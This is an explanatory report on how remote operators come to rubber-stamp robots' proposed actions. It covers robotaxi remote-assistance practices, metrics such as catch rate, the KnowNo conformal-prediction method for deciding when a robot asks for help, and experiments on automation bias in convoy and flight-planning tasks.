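# Rubber-stamping when remote operators confirm actions proposed by robots

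## What it means for a remote operator to confirm a robot's proposal

Driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones and other fleet robots run on their own software for most of the day. When the software cannot resolve a situation, many of them contact a person in a distant office, who looks at the camera pictures and replies. This is usually called remote assistance, meaning that a distant human gives information or advice to a robot that still controls its own movement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the job at Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises human drivers. Sometimes the person simply approves an action the robot has already proposed. Rubber-stamping happens when that approval no longer depends on whether the robot was right, and the worry is that it becomes more likely as one person serves more robots.

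In an ordinary case, a Motional robotaxi pulls into a pick-up area and encounters unusual traffic controls. It stops and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with a description of the situation and a plan. An agent there may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round the blockage by the outer lane. The car then checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. Samuel Wempe, Motional's head of government relations, gave this example in a March 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff.

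The plan that the car sends is a proposal, meaning any path, manoeuvre, task plan or reading of the scene that a robot sends to a human before acting on it. The agent's approval is a confirmation, which lets the robot act. The car's last look at the road is an on-board check, the robot's own test of an instruction before carrying it out. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would refuse dangerous advice, but a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

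### The forms of remote help

Remote help takes several forms, including approving a plan, and they differ in how much of the decision the human makes. Sometimes the human only supplies a fact. In *Fleet response* (2024), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own service, a car reaches a construction site with oddly placed cones. The software contacts an agent to confirm which lane they close, then works out the path itself. The wording of the question matters because an agent has to look at the scene to answer "Which lane do the cones close?" but can agree to "Do the cones close the left lane?" without looking, since that question already proposes an answer.

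A robot's software can also draft two or three plans and let the operator pick one. Picking calls for some comparison, which approving a single plan does not, but the operator can choose only from the plans drafted. An operator who always picks the first plan listed contributes nothing to the decision.

When a robot requests approval for a path or plan, the operator judges it only after the robot has produced it. That approval can permit behaviour that the robot's ordinary rules do not allow. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for public transit, told Markey in her company's reply that its agents may approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

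In harder situations, the human draws the path. Waymo's agents can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a whole route past an obstacle. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can also suggest paths. In these cases the human proposes and the machine approves. May Mobility's software, for example, can reject, adjust or delay a route that an agent suggests. An inattentive operator can still draw a bad path, but has no ready-made one to approve without checking.

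Remote driving leaves the whole decision to the human. Strictly speaking, it is not remote assistance, because the robot no longer controls its own movement. In Tesla's letter, Karen Steakley described it as a last resort in which an operator may take over a car moving at no more than 2 mph and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

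Operators can rubber-stamp only an answer that someone else has prepared. Rubber-stamping is therefore a risk when they approve a proposal, pick from a list, or respond to a question that contains its own answer. It hardly arises when they have to draw something or drive the robot themselves.

It also matters what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose a delivery robot finds the pavement blocked by scaffolding and proposes to roll down the kerb, follow the edge of the road for ten metres and climb back up. Under management by consent, the robot waits at the kerb until the operator approves, so overlooking the request delays the delivery. Under management by exception, the robot displays the same plan and sets off after, say, fifteen seconds unless the operator objects, so overlooking the request lets the robot enter the road with nobody watching.

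Real services do not always fit one label. Aurora's trucks come close to consent with a safe way out, since a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo is harder to classify. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, wrote in the company's reply to Markey that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and that the software settles the vast majority of its requests before any agent answers. After a collision, an operator gets an alert to confirm that it happened, but the car is designed to pull over with or without that confirmation. An operator's confirmation therefore doesn't always affect what the car does, and it matters for safety only when the robot would not have moved without it.

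### When a yes carries no information

The easiest figure to get from a log of confirmations is the approval rate, the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that operators approve. On its own, it gives almost no information about how well operators check proposals. An approval rate of 97% is harmless if 97% of the proposals are right and the operator has rejected the others. The quality of the check depends on whether the operator would have answered differently had the proposal been wrong.

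Suppose that 1,000 proposals reach an operator and 30 of them are wrong. The prevalence, the share of wrong proposals among those that reach the operator, is 3%. One operator studies each proposal, approves the 970 good ones and refuses the 30 wrong ones. A second operator hardly looks and refuses 30 more or less at random. On average, about 29 of the second operator's refusals fall on good proposals and one on a wrong proposal. Both operators have an approval rate of 97%, but the second lets about 29 wrong proposals through.

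Two other measures distinguish the two operators. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects, which is 100% for the careful operator and about 3% for the other. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct proposals that the operator rejects, which is zero for the careful operator and about 3% for the other. Rubber-stamping, or nominal confirmation, is approval that depends so little on whether the proposal is correct that the catch rate is close to the false-rejection rate.

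A line of algebra shows why the comparison between those two rates is the one to make. Write p for the prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false-rejection rate. Then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c).

If c equals f, the right-hand side reduces to 1 − f, which does not depend on p, so the approval rate would stay the same even if the robots' proposals became far worse. The share of wrong plans among the approved ones would also be p, the same as among all the proposals.

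The definition depends on the pattern of an operator's answers, not on speed or diligence as such. An experienced operator may spot a bad path in two seconds, while a slow one may stare at the screen for a minute and still agree with whatever is on it. An operator who approves everything is a rubber stamp even in a week when every proposal happened to be right. Nominal confirmation is also a matter of degree. An operator who refuses 20% of wrong proposals and 1% of right ones can tell them apart to some extent, but still lets 80% of the wrong ones go ahead.

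No one can tell from a single confirmation whether the operator rubber-stamped the proposal. Finding out takes many proposals, some of them wrong, and someone who knows which ones are wrong. Where wrong proposals are rare, a fleet may have to wait a long time for enough of them, so testers use seeded errors to measure the catch rate. A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that a tester puts into the queue and that has no effect in the world, even if the operator confirms it.

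The proportion of proposals that are wrong can also change over time. According to Wempe, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, but that share has since fallen to about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Most requests now concern other situations, and there is no reason to assume that the cars' proposals are wrong equally often in those. Even if Motional had published a catch rate for 2022, we could infer little from it about the cars it runs now.

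### Trust, weariness and the missing picture

Operators can rubber-stamp a proposal for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Motional's car in the pick-up area might propose a lane change into the path of a worker who is about to step out from behind a van.

One operator approves because the car is usually right and there is presumably a good reason for its proposal. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The operator could have looked for the worker but saw no need to.

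Another operator approves because this is the sixtieth lane change since lunch and the previous fifty-nine were fine. This is approval fatigue, the decline in an operator's attention to each request as they approve more similar ones. Even an operator who distrusts the software may approve requests mechanically by the end of a shift.

A third operator is rested and sceptical, but approves because the van hides the worker from every camera, or because the queue leaves eight seconds for a scene that takes twenty to understand. This operator's judgement may be sound, but they lack the time or information to use it well. Remote staff are more likely to face this problem because they often haven't seen what led up to the scene. Waymo's agents, for example, do not follow particular cars. They take a request from a common pool, spend what the company calls a matter of seconds on it, and then take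 another from a different vehicle.

The three approvals look identical in the log, but changing the conditions would distinguish them. Automation bias should show up on the first request of the day, approval fatigue should grow with the number of requests already handled, and a missing camera angle should hinder a rested operator as much as a tired one. Warning operators not to trust the machine too much won't help one who cannot see behind the van. In practice the causes mix, and a short time limit probably makes it more tempting to rely on the machine's suggestion.

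### How many robots one person serves

Waymo has published the clearest staffing figure. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) the company reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That makes roughly 43 cars per person, and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put the fleet at over 3,800 in September 2026. With February's staffing that would be about 54 cars per person, but Waymo may well have added staff since. (Jalopnik also took the 70 for the number of agents Waymo employs. Waymo had counted those on duty at one moment, and a service that runs day and night needs several times as many on its payroll.)

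Chinese robotaxi companies started with far fewer vehicles per remote operator. Regulators there long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a secondary source. Tiancheng Lou, technology chief of Pony.ai, one of the largest of these companies, told investors on its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that it was on track to reach one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year.

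It is not clear whether Pony.ai reached that ratio. On its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), in March, Lou claimed better efficiency in remote assistance and a fleet of more than 1,400 vehicles, but did not repeat the ratio. The fleet had grown to 1,975 by 30 June, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026). Cheng reported in *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving* that Peng, the chief executive, expects staff per vehicle not to rise significantly even if the fleet expands fast, but Peng was counting ground crews and logistics staff as well as remote operators. It is also risky to compare a bare ratio like 1:30 with Waymo's 43, because it is unclear whether the ratio counts people on duty or people employed, and cars on the road or cars in the fleet.

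The number of cars per person is a poor guide to operator load, the share of working time an operator spends handling requests. Waymo's figures imply about 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty, since 70 agents around the clock work 11,760 hours a week and the cars give over 400,000 rides in that time. If every second ride led to one request and each request took half a minute, the load would be about 14%, and agents would spend most of the shift waiting. If every ride led to three such requests, the load would be 85%, and a queue would form at every busy moment. Both loads are possible with 43 cars per person, and the missing number is how often the cars send requests.

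In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of those sessions human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey has since urged the US road-safety regulator to investigate and is working on a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

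The companies gave reasons for not publishing their request counts. McNamara wrote that Waymo keeps detailed counts by city and time of day, that requests per mile have fallen materially, and that the counts would show competitors how far its engineering has come. He added that the raw number means little when the software resolves most requests itself. DuPuis argued that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. A Waymo request that lapses after two seconds does differ from a May Mobility vehicle waiting for approval to leave its normal behaviour. That difference is a reason to publish the counts with definitions, and to report separately the requests on which a movement depended.

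Even full answers to Markey would not have shown whether operators catch wrong proposals. The share of sessions in which a human altered the plan is close to the share of proposals that operators rejected, and either of the two operators above could have produced a figure of 3%. Approval rates and catch rates in the field are both unknown. Motional scores its agents on whether they complete the interaction and how long it takes, and Waymo scores correctness and handling time. At Tesla, trained leads audit a random selection of help requests to see whether the operator took the right action. An operator who quickly approves a wrong plan can score well on Motional's measures if nothing goes wrong. Audits like Tesla's could yield a catch rate if the auditors identified the wrong proposals and counted how many the operator had rejected.

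## When a robot asks for approval and what it shows the operator

An operator can catch a wrong proposal only if it appears on the screen. The robot's software shapes the operator's check by determining which proposals appear and supplying the pictures and wording that come with them.

### What makes a robot ask

Low confidence is one reason a robot asks for approval. *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a European patent application for Waymo, describes a car whose planning software scores each path it considers. If no path scores above a set threshold, the car sends a request with its candidate paths attached. A patent application covers what a company wants to protect, and Waymo might not use the design in this form.

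A car may also understand the road clearly but lack permission to act. Motional's *Smart Choices*, an account of the company's remote service, gives the example of a road where the only way forward crosses a lane divider, which the car may not do by itself. A fleet could go further and require its cars to ask however confident they are, for example at every traffic light that has lost power.

Motional's agents step in when a car stops and does not start moving again, perhaps because something is blocking a sensor. Obinna Asinugo, who leads development of the service, said that in most cases the software has options but has not selected one.

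A confidence trigger sends no request when the software is wrong but confident. A rule trigger brings some of those mistakes to an operator, because the car must request approval at a dark traffic light even when it has confidently misread the junction. It also sends many requests in which the car was right, which lowers the share of wrong proposals in the queue.

### What reaches the screen

When a Waymo car sends a request, the agent can watch live video from its exterior cameras and rewind it to see how the scene developed. The agent also gets a three-dimensional drawing of the car's surroundings as its software perceives them. The drawing comes from the same software that needs help, so it will omit any pedestrian the software missed. An agent who looks only at the drawing is checking the proposal against the same reading of the scene that produced it. The video allows a more independent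 check, if the agent has time to compare the two.

The screen in Winter and Nihalani's application contains more advice. It can show a road map, how long the car has been stuck and the software's explanation of why. It also draws the proposed paths over the camera view. In their example, another car has broken down in the middle of a junction. Path A goes round it, with 94% confidence and 15 minutes of extra travel. Path B turns down another street, with 98% confidence and 25 extra minutes. The operator picks one, and the system turns the choice into navigation instructions, in some versions only after a simulated car has driven the path successfully.

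The application also covers ways to narrow the choice further. The system can colour the paths by confidence, remove those below a threshold before the operator sees them, or recommend a route that other vehicles have already driven there. Winter and Nihalani present this as a way to speed up assistance, so that one operator may be able to help more vehicles. The operator only has to compare two lines and two percentages, which takes less time and less visual checking.

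Another part of the same design requires more of the operator. The car in the example may have sent its request because it expected the broken-down car to drive on. The screen shows that prediction as a path, and if the operator deletes it, the car that sent the request works out new proposals. The application's main claim concerns this step. Deleting the prediction corrects the mistake that led to the bad plans, which choosing between paths A and B does not. But the operator has to notice that the other car is not moving, and the percentages don't help with that.

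Motional's agents can draw a path themselves. The car proposes several solutions, and Asinugo described the agent's role as giving human input on whether the preferred one is best. Drawing a path takes only seconds, according to Motional, but approving one is faster, so an agent under pressure has a reason to approve.

### While the request is open

A Waymo car mostly resolves its own requests, but a Motional car stays stopped while it waits for an answer. The wait usually lasts seconds, or about a minute in a hard case. Asinugo said that ideally passengers would not notice the exchange. That goal puts the agent under some time pressure even when no other requests are waiting.

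The network adds little delay. The companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their average one-way delays ran from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Motional's 300 milliseconds was for the trip from car to agent, and the return took only 80. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 40 centimetres in 300 milliseconds but 14 metres in the ten seconds an agent might spend studying the scene. Most of the risk that an answer is out of date therefore comes from the agent's thinking time, which is why cars run an on-board check before they move.

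Several companies design their vehicles to stop safely if the link fails or slows too much, typically by pulling off the road, as Aurora's trucks do. Markey's staff objected that this assumes the vehicle can stop safely without the help it has just asked for.

### How KnowNo sets the threshold

A confidence of 94% is useful only if the software is right about 94 times in 100 when it reports that figure. Software can give bad plans high scores, and language models, the software behind chatbots, often do. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help that works even if the scores are inaccurate. They tested it on robot arms and on a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen. These machines are more like warehouse picking arms and household humanoids than cars, but the trials used single robots rather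 than a fleet.

KnowNo gives a language model a list of the objects around the robot and a person's instruction, both as text, and the model writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and asks the model to name the correct one by its letter. Each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter. Using single letters matters because longer sentences get lower probabilities whatever they mean. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot asked for help every time when the researchers scored whole sentences, and 79% of the time when they scored letters.

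The next step is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a chosen chance of containing the right one. The designer picks an error level ε, say 0.2, and collects N example scenes in which a person has marked the correct option. For each scene i, the software records how far the model fell short of full confidence in the correct option:

κᵢ = 1 − (score of the correct option in scene i).

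It sorts these N shortfalls from smallest to largest and sets q to the one in position k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The delivery robot in front of the scaffolding can serve as an example. Suppose that its makers have nine labelled scenes of blocked pavements, and that the model gave the correct option these scores: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The shortfalls run from 0.05 to 0.90. With ε = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the eighth shortfall is 0.70, and the threshold is 0.30. With ε = 0.1, k is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.10. The robot now scores its options at the scaffolding:

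| Option | Score | Kept at ε = 0.2 | Kept at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the edge of the road | 0.48 | yes | yes |
| Cross to the other pavement | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| Wait for the way to clear | 0.12 | no | yes |
| Go back and take another street | 0.05 | no | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | no | no |

Either way more than one option remains, so the robot asks, and a lower tolerance for error gives the operator a longer list. If the model had instead scored the road at 0.75 and the other pavement at 0.15, the robot would still ask at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.2 only the road would remain and the robot would roll off the kerb without asking.

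The method guarantees that the kept set contains the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new scene comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first eight is therefore at least 8 in 10, and in all those cases the correct option passes the threshold. The guarantee holds even for a weak model, but the operator has to answer more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that favoured certain letters, the planner still met its 85% target but would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

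For tasks with several steps, the researchers treat each whole task as one example and use the lowest score the model gave to any correct step in it, so the guarantee covers the entire sequence.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only on average across scenes. Suppose nine scenes in ten are easy, and the kept set contains the correct option in 95% of them. The remaining tenth are all roadworks, where it never does. Overall, the set contains the correct option in 85.5% of scenes, which meets an 85% target even though the method fails in every roadworks scene.

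The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of example scenes, so a designer may be unlucky with the one set collected. Ren and colleagues correct for this by using 400 scenes and setting a higher target than they need. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, they would have to calibrate at roughly 89%.

The old and new scenes must also be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the statistics, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. A fleet that moves into a new city or a snowy month breaks that condition, and its makers would need to label new scenes.

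The guarantee also assumes that the text describes everything in the scene that matters and that the robot can carry out whatever plan is chosen. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the wheeled robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

For rubber-stamping, the most important assumption is that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues prove their result for someone who picks the right option whenever it is on the list and halts the robot whenever it is not, and they leave human error to future work. If the robot asks for help in a share a of scenes and the person picks wrongly in a share w of those, the success rate can fall by up to a × w. In the kitchen trials, the robot asked 67% of the time, so a person who errs one time in ten could lower an 85% guarantee by nearly 7 points, to about 78%.

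A rubber-stamping operator does much more damage. If the operator always approves the option the model scored highest, the robot does exactly what it would have done without asking. Ren and colleagues measured that case for comparison. In the kitchen, the plan was right 62% of the time without help and 87% with it. For an arm that sorted toy food onto plates, the figures were 41% and 76%. Nearly all the benefit of asking came from scenes where the person disagreed with the model's first choice. The arm also asked for help at 58% of its steps, so a person serving many such robots could easily tire.

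### Later methods that ask less, or ask differently

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) later tried to cut the number of requests in *CoFineLLM* by training a small language model with a penalty for keeping extra options, applied only when the correct option was already in the set. On simulated errands such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key, with a 95% target, the model asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It finished 50% of errands without any help, compared with 41%, and both versions got 98.7% of errands right.

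Since accuracy held steady, the requests that disappeared were probably ones where the model's first choice had been correct. An operator should then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them should need a real decision. Wang and colleagues still assume, as KnowNo does, that the person chooses correctly or stops the robot.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it picks. Their robot arm draws ten possible movements from its control software, and a second model predicts the result of each. A third model describes those results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Conformal prediction then narrows down a list of these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If one movement remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question.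 If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm by hand, and the recorded correction becomes training data.

This separates two kinds of request that look alike from the robot's side but require different effort from a human. Saying which hole the user meant takes a few words, while guiding the arm takes skill and attention. Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of steps in which a person intervened, and counted a question as one step. In the block task the share was 5%, compared with 26% for an older method that asks whenever several copies of the control software disagree. They argue that disagreement is a poor trigger because there may be several good ways to pick up a cup, and the copies may choose different ones.

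The method assumes the user's reply is correct. The software adds the answer to the instruction and checks again, repeating until one option is left. A careless reply therefore becomes part of the instruction, and later checks compare the robot's movements with it. The guarantee also depends on the verbal descriptions matching what the arm would do, which the user cannot verify from the question.

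### What a request leaves out

Even an attentive operator can judge only the options shown, and the best plan may not be among them. KnowNo shows the operator "an option not listed here" only if the model scores it above the threshold. In the scaffolding example that option scored 0.02, so an operator would have seen the road and the other pavement and might never have thought of sending the robot round by another street. The filter in Waymo's application has a similar effect, because it removes a path that the software underrates before an operator can consider it.

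Yuan and colleagues ran into this problem in a task where a user asked the arm to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. Sometimes all ten movements ended in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favoured that hole and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. It gave some weight to "none of the above" when the researchers made it first list the possible meanings of the instruction. A drawing tool like Motional's lets the operator supply a missing plan, but only if the operator thinks of it.

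Objects can also be missing or misnamed. The detector in the food-sorting experiment often had trouble telling dark toys apart, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues did not put them in the same scene. Their software could rephrase a pair of options as a friendlier question, "Do you like peanut butter or not?" If the detector had mistaken the patty for peanut butter, a person who likes peanut butter and dislikes patties could have answered truthfully and sent the patty to the wrong plate. The original options would have contained the same mistake, but a camera picture beside the question would have given the person a chance to spot it.

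Other evidence is outside the robot's view altogether. If the car stopped because of something its camera couldn't see, the operator can't see it either. Rewinding the video from the same cameras helps only if the car had a better angle as it approached, and it may never have had one on the worker hidden behind the van. In that case the safe answer is to hold the car until the space behind the van comes into view, but the operator can give that answer only if the request offers more than a choice of paths.

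## Why operators accept wrong proposals

Operators also approve wrong proposals when evidence of the error is available. Psychologists have studied this for more than thirty years, mostly with pilots and students, by having a machine give some bad advice and counting how many people follow it. The experiments closest to fleet robots come from the US Army Research Laboratory, where people supervised a small simulated convoy while a software agent called RoboLeader proposed changes to the convoy's route.

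### Detours for a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 60 people each, recruited through a Florida university and aged 21 on average. Each participant led three vehicles through a simulated town: their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible dangers ahead, such as a roadside bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic. A commander sent text messages saying whether a danger was real or had cleared. Whenever the convoy approached a marked danger, RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

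Over three half-hour missions, each participant received 18 proposals, 6 of them wrong. The evidence against the wrong ones came in the commander's messages, mixed with messages meant for other units. Participants also had to spot hostile figures in the camera pictures and answer the commander's questions, but they weren't rushed when deciding on a proposal. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, which everyone managed, and the simulation then paused until they answered.

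The experiments differed in what the map showed. In one, the icons covered only the convoy's current route, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the other, the icons covered the detour as well. The table gives averages for the 20 people in each experiment who saw only the proposal. (Other groups also got RoboLeader's reasons, which made a difference with the one-route map.)

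| | Dangers shown on the current route only | Dangers shown on both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Catch rate | 46% | 83% |
| Right detours rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 3.75 |
| False-rejection rate | 7% | 31% |
| Time to decide | 7.6 seconds | 10.9 seconds |

With the one-route map, participants approved more than half of the wrong detours and refused only 7% of the right ones. On average, they could tell good detours from bad ones to some extent, but they were heavily biased towards approving. Wright and colleagues called their performance on the wrong detours no better than chance, but someone tossing a coin would also have refused half of the right ones.

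That average hides large differences between people. Two of the 20 caught all six wrong detours, and six caught none. Someone who caught none was not distinguishing wrong detours from good ones, however many good ones they refused. A fleet manager who measured only the team's average catch rate could therefore fail to notice that several operators were rubber-stamping.

Showing the dangers on both routes cut wrong approvals by more than two-thirds, but participants also refused over four times as many good detours. The total number of right answers hardly changed, at about 14 out of 18 with the one-route map and 13 with the other. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, has a measure for this situation. It separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general readiness to refuse:

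d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate),

where z converts a rate into a score on the standard normal curve. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 with the one-route map and 1.5 with the two-route map. By this rough calculation, people got hardly any better at judging detours when they had more information. They became more willing to refuse, probably because they could now see what might go wrong on the detour, while the others had been assured that it was safe.

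In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 30 of which were wrong, operators who refused at the same rates as the one-route group would catch 14 wrong proposals and refuse 69 good ones. At the two-route group's rates, they would catch 25 wrong proposals and refuse 303 good ones. The second result is safer but leaves many robots idle. Real operators would probably refuse less often than either group, because far fewer than one in three of the proposals they see are wrong.

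Haste does not explain the wrong approvals. With the one-route map, participants took about 8.0 seconds over the detours they wrongly accepted and 7.5 seconds over those they rightly refused, a difference too small to be meaningful. Poor memory may have contributed. In the two-route experiment, people who did worse on a working-memory test accepted more of the wrong detours, though the test explained only about 8% of the variation between people. This would be consistent with participants forgetting the commander's message a minute after reading it.

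Neither experiment included a group that planned without RoboLeader. Some people would have taken needless detours anyway, so we cannot attribute every wrong approval to RoboLeader's advice.

### When a route is already on the map

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to replan flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes without suggestions, clicking from one navigation point to the next while the computer worked out fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept within limits on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten saw a computer-made route on the map as soon as they opened a case. All of them had the same weather data.

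In one case a line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland, and all 30 pilots chose to pass north of it. In each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots flew the computer's route, which ran close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose that route, and six stayed further north. Six of the pilots who drew their own routes worked out more than one in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

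Layton and colleagues looked at what each tool made the pilots do, because they thought it shallow to say that the pilots trusted the computer too much. A pilot who drew a route had to choose the next point where the route turned past the storm. He therefore looked closely at that part of the map, saw how near one leg came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. A pilot who received a finished route saw a line across the whole country that avoided the weather, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it. The computer had treated the forecast as certain, and a pilot who saw only the finished route had little reason to question that.

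This is good evidence that a proposal frames the search, because the groups had looked at much the same weather. Nine of the ten pilots who drew their own routes opened the radar picture, as did nine of the ten who got a route automatically, but the two groups were trying to answer different questions when they looked at it. Layton and colleagues, the designers, had predicted in general terms that pilots given a route would think less about uncertainty, but even they did not foresee that it would matter in this case.

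Both the close route and the wider one were reasonable, so the case doesn't show how often people catch wrong proposals. But a remote operator shown a path around a broken-down car is in much the same position as the pilots who were given the finished route. The operator naturally checks whether the path hits anything, while someone who had to draw it would be more likely to ask how much room to leave in case another driver pulled out.

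### Evidence unread and evidence overruled

In other experiments, the machine's advice contradicted evidence that people could have checked. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, and its recommendations were usually but not always right. These students made errors of omission, missing events the computer did not point out, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when the gauges, which were always right, contradicted them. Students without the computer did better at monitoring.

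*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes errors of omission and commission in older automated systems, and reports evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. An operator of a robot fleet makes an error of commission by approving a wrong proposal. An error of omission can occur when a confident robot misreads the scene and sends no request.

Operators may make errors of commission because they never look at the evidence, or because they look at it and trust the machine's judgement over their own. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) concluded in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that both causes contributed to their students' errors. The students failed to take contrary information into account and also believed that the computer's judgement was superior to their own. Making the evidence more prominent helps operators who never looked, but those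 who looked and deferred need to know how often the machine is wrong in similar scenes.

Operators may look at the evidence and still defer to a wrong proposal. An experimenter can isolate this cause by asking for a person's own answer before showing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with computer advice, uses this approach, which Goddard and colleagues had proposed in a 2012 review. It counts negative consultations, the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then changes the answer after seeing wrong advice. Failure to look can't explain these cases, because the person must have looked at the evidence to judge correctly. But the method makes everyone look before the advice arrives, so a remote operator who would normally approve a path without glancing at the video would do well in this test.

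The kind of help the machine gives also matters. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested people matching military targets with units that could fire on them. It compared an aid that only organised the information with aids that recommended what to do. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong outputs reduced accuracy more if the aid had made a recommendation. *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) described a similar effect in people redirecting cruise missiles in flight. A recommended missile helped them when it was right and led them to worse choices when it was wrong. These results support asking an operator which lane the cones close off rather than asking them to approve a path, at least when the operator can answer in a few seconds.

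Sometimes people examine a proposal but cannot tell from it what the machine will do. *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 experienced Boeing 757 pilots, whose consent the automation needed before acting. The pilots flew simulated descents in which an instruction from air traffic control contained incompatible goals, or the automation would have carried it out inappropriately. They often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure. Consent is a weak check if people cannot work out what they are agreeing to. A remote operator has the same difficulty when a path looks fine as a line on a camera picture but the car's timing or speed makes it dangerous.

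### Whose decision it is

Some researchers suspect that people relax because they share the decision with a machine, much as a person in a group may leave the effort to the others. The experiments don't test this directly, but one way to study it is to add a second person. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer had not pointed out and to follow its wrong recommendations. If a fleet responds to bad approvals by having two people approve each request, the second person may not catch what the first one missed.

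Making one person answerable had more effect. In the accountability experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This fits the idea of shared responsibility, since the students now had a decision of their own to defend, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that people check more carefully when they expect to be questioned about what they saw.

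Operators probably approve faster when they expect questions about handling time, and check proposals more carefully when they expect questions about correctness. Of the ways robotaxi companies judge their staff, Tesla's random audits come closest to the accountability that worked in the laboratory. They would come closer if operators had to explain some of their approvals as well as their mistakes.

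In the crew experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss events that the computer failed to flag. This is encouraging for confirmations, where the error to prevent is following a wrong recommendation. The benefit may fade, though, because a warning given an hour before a test is fresher than one from an induction course six months ago.

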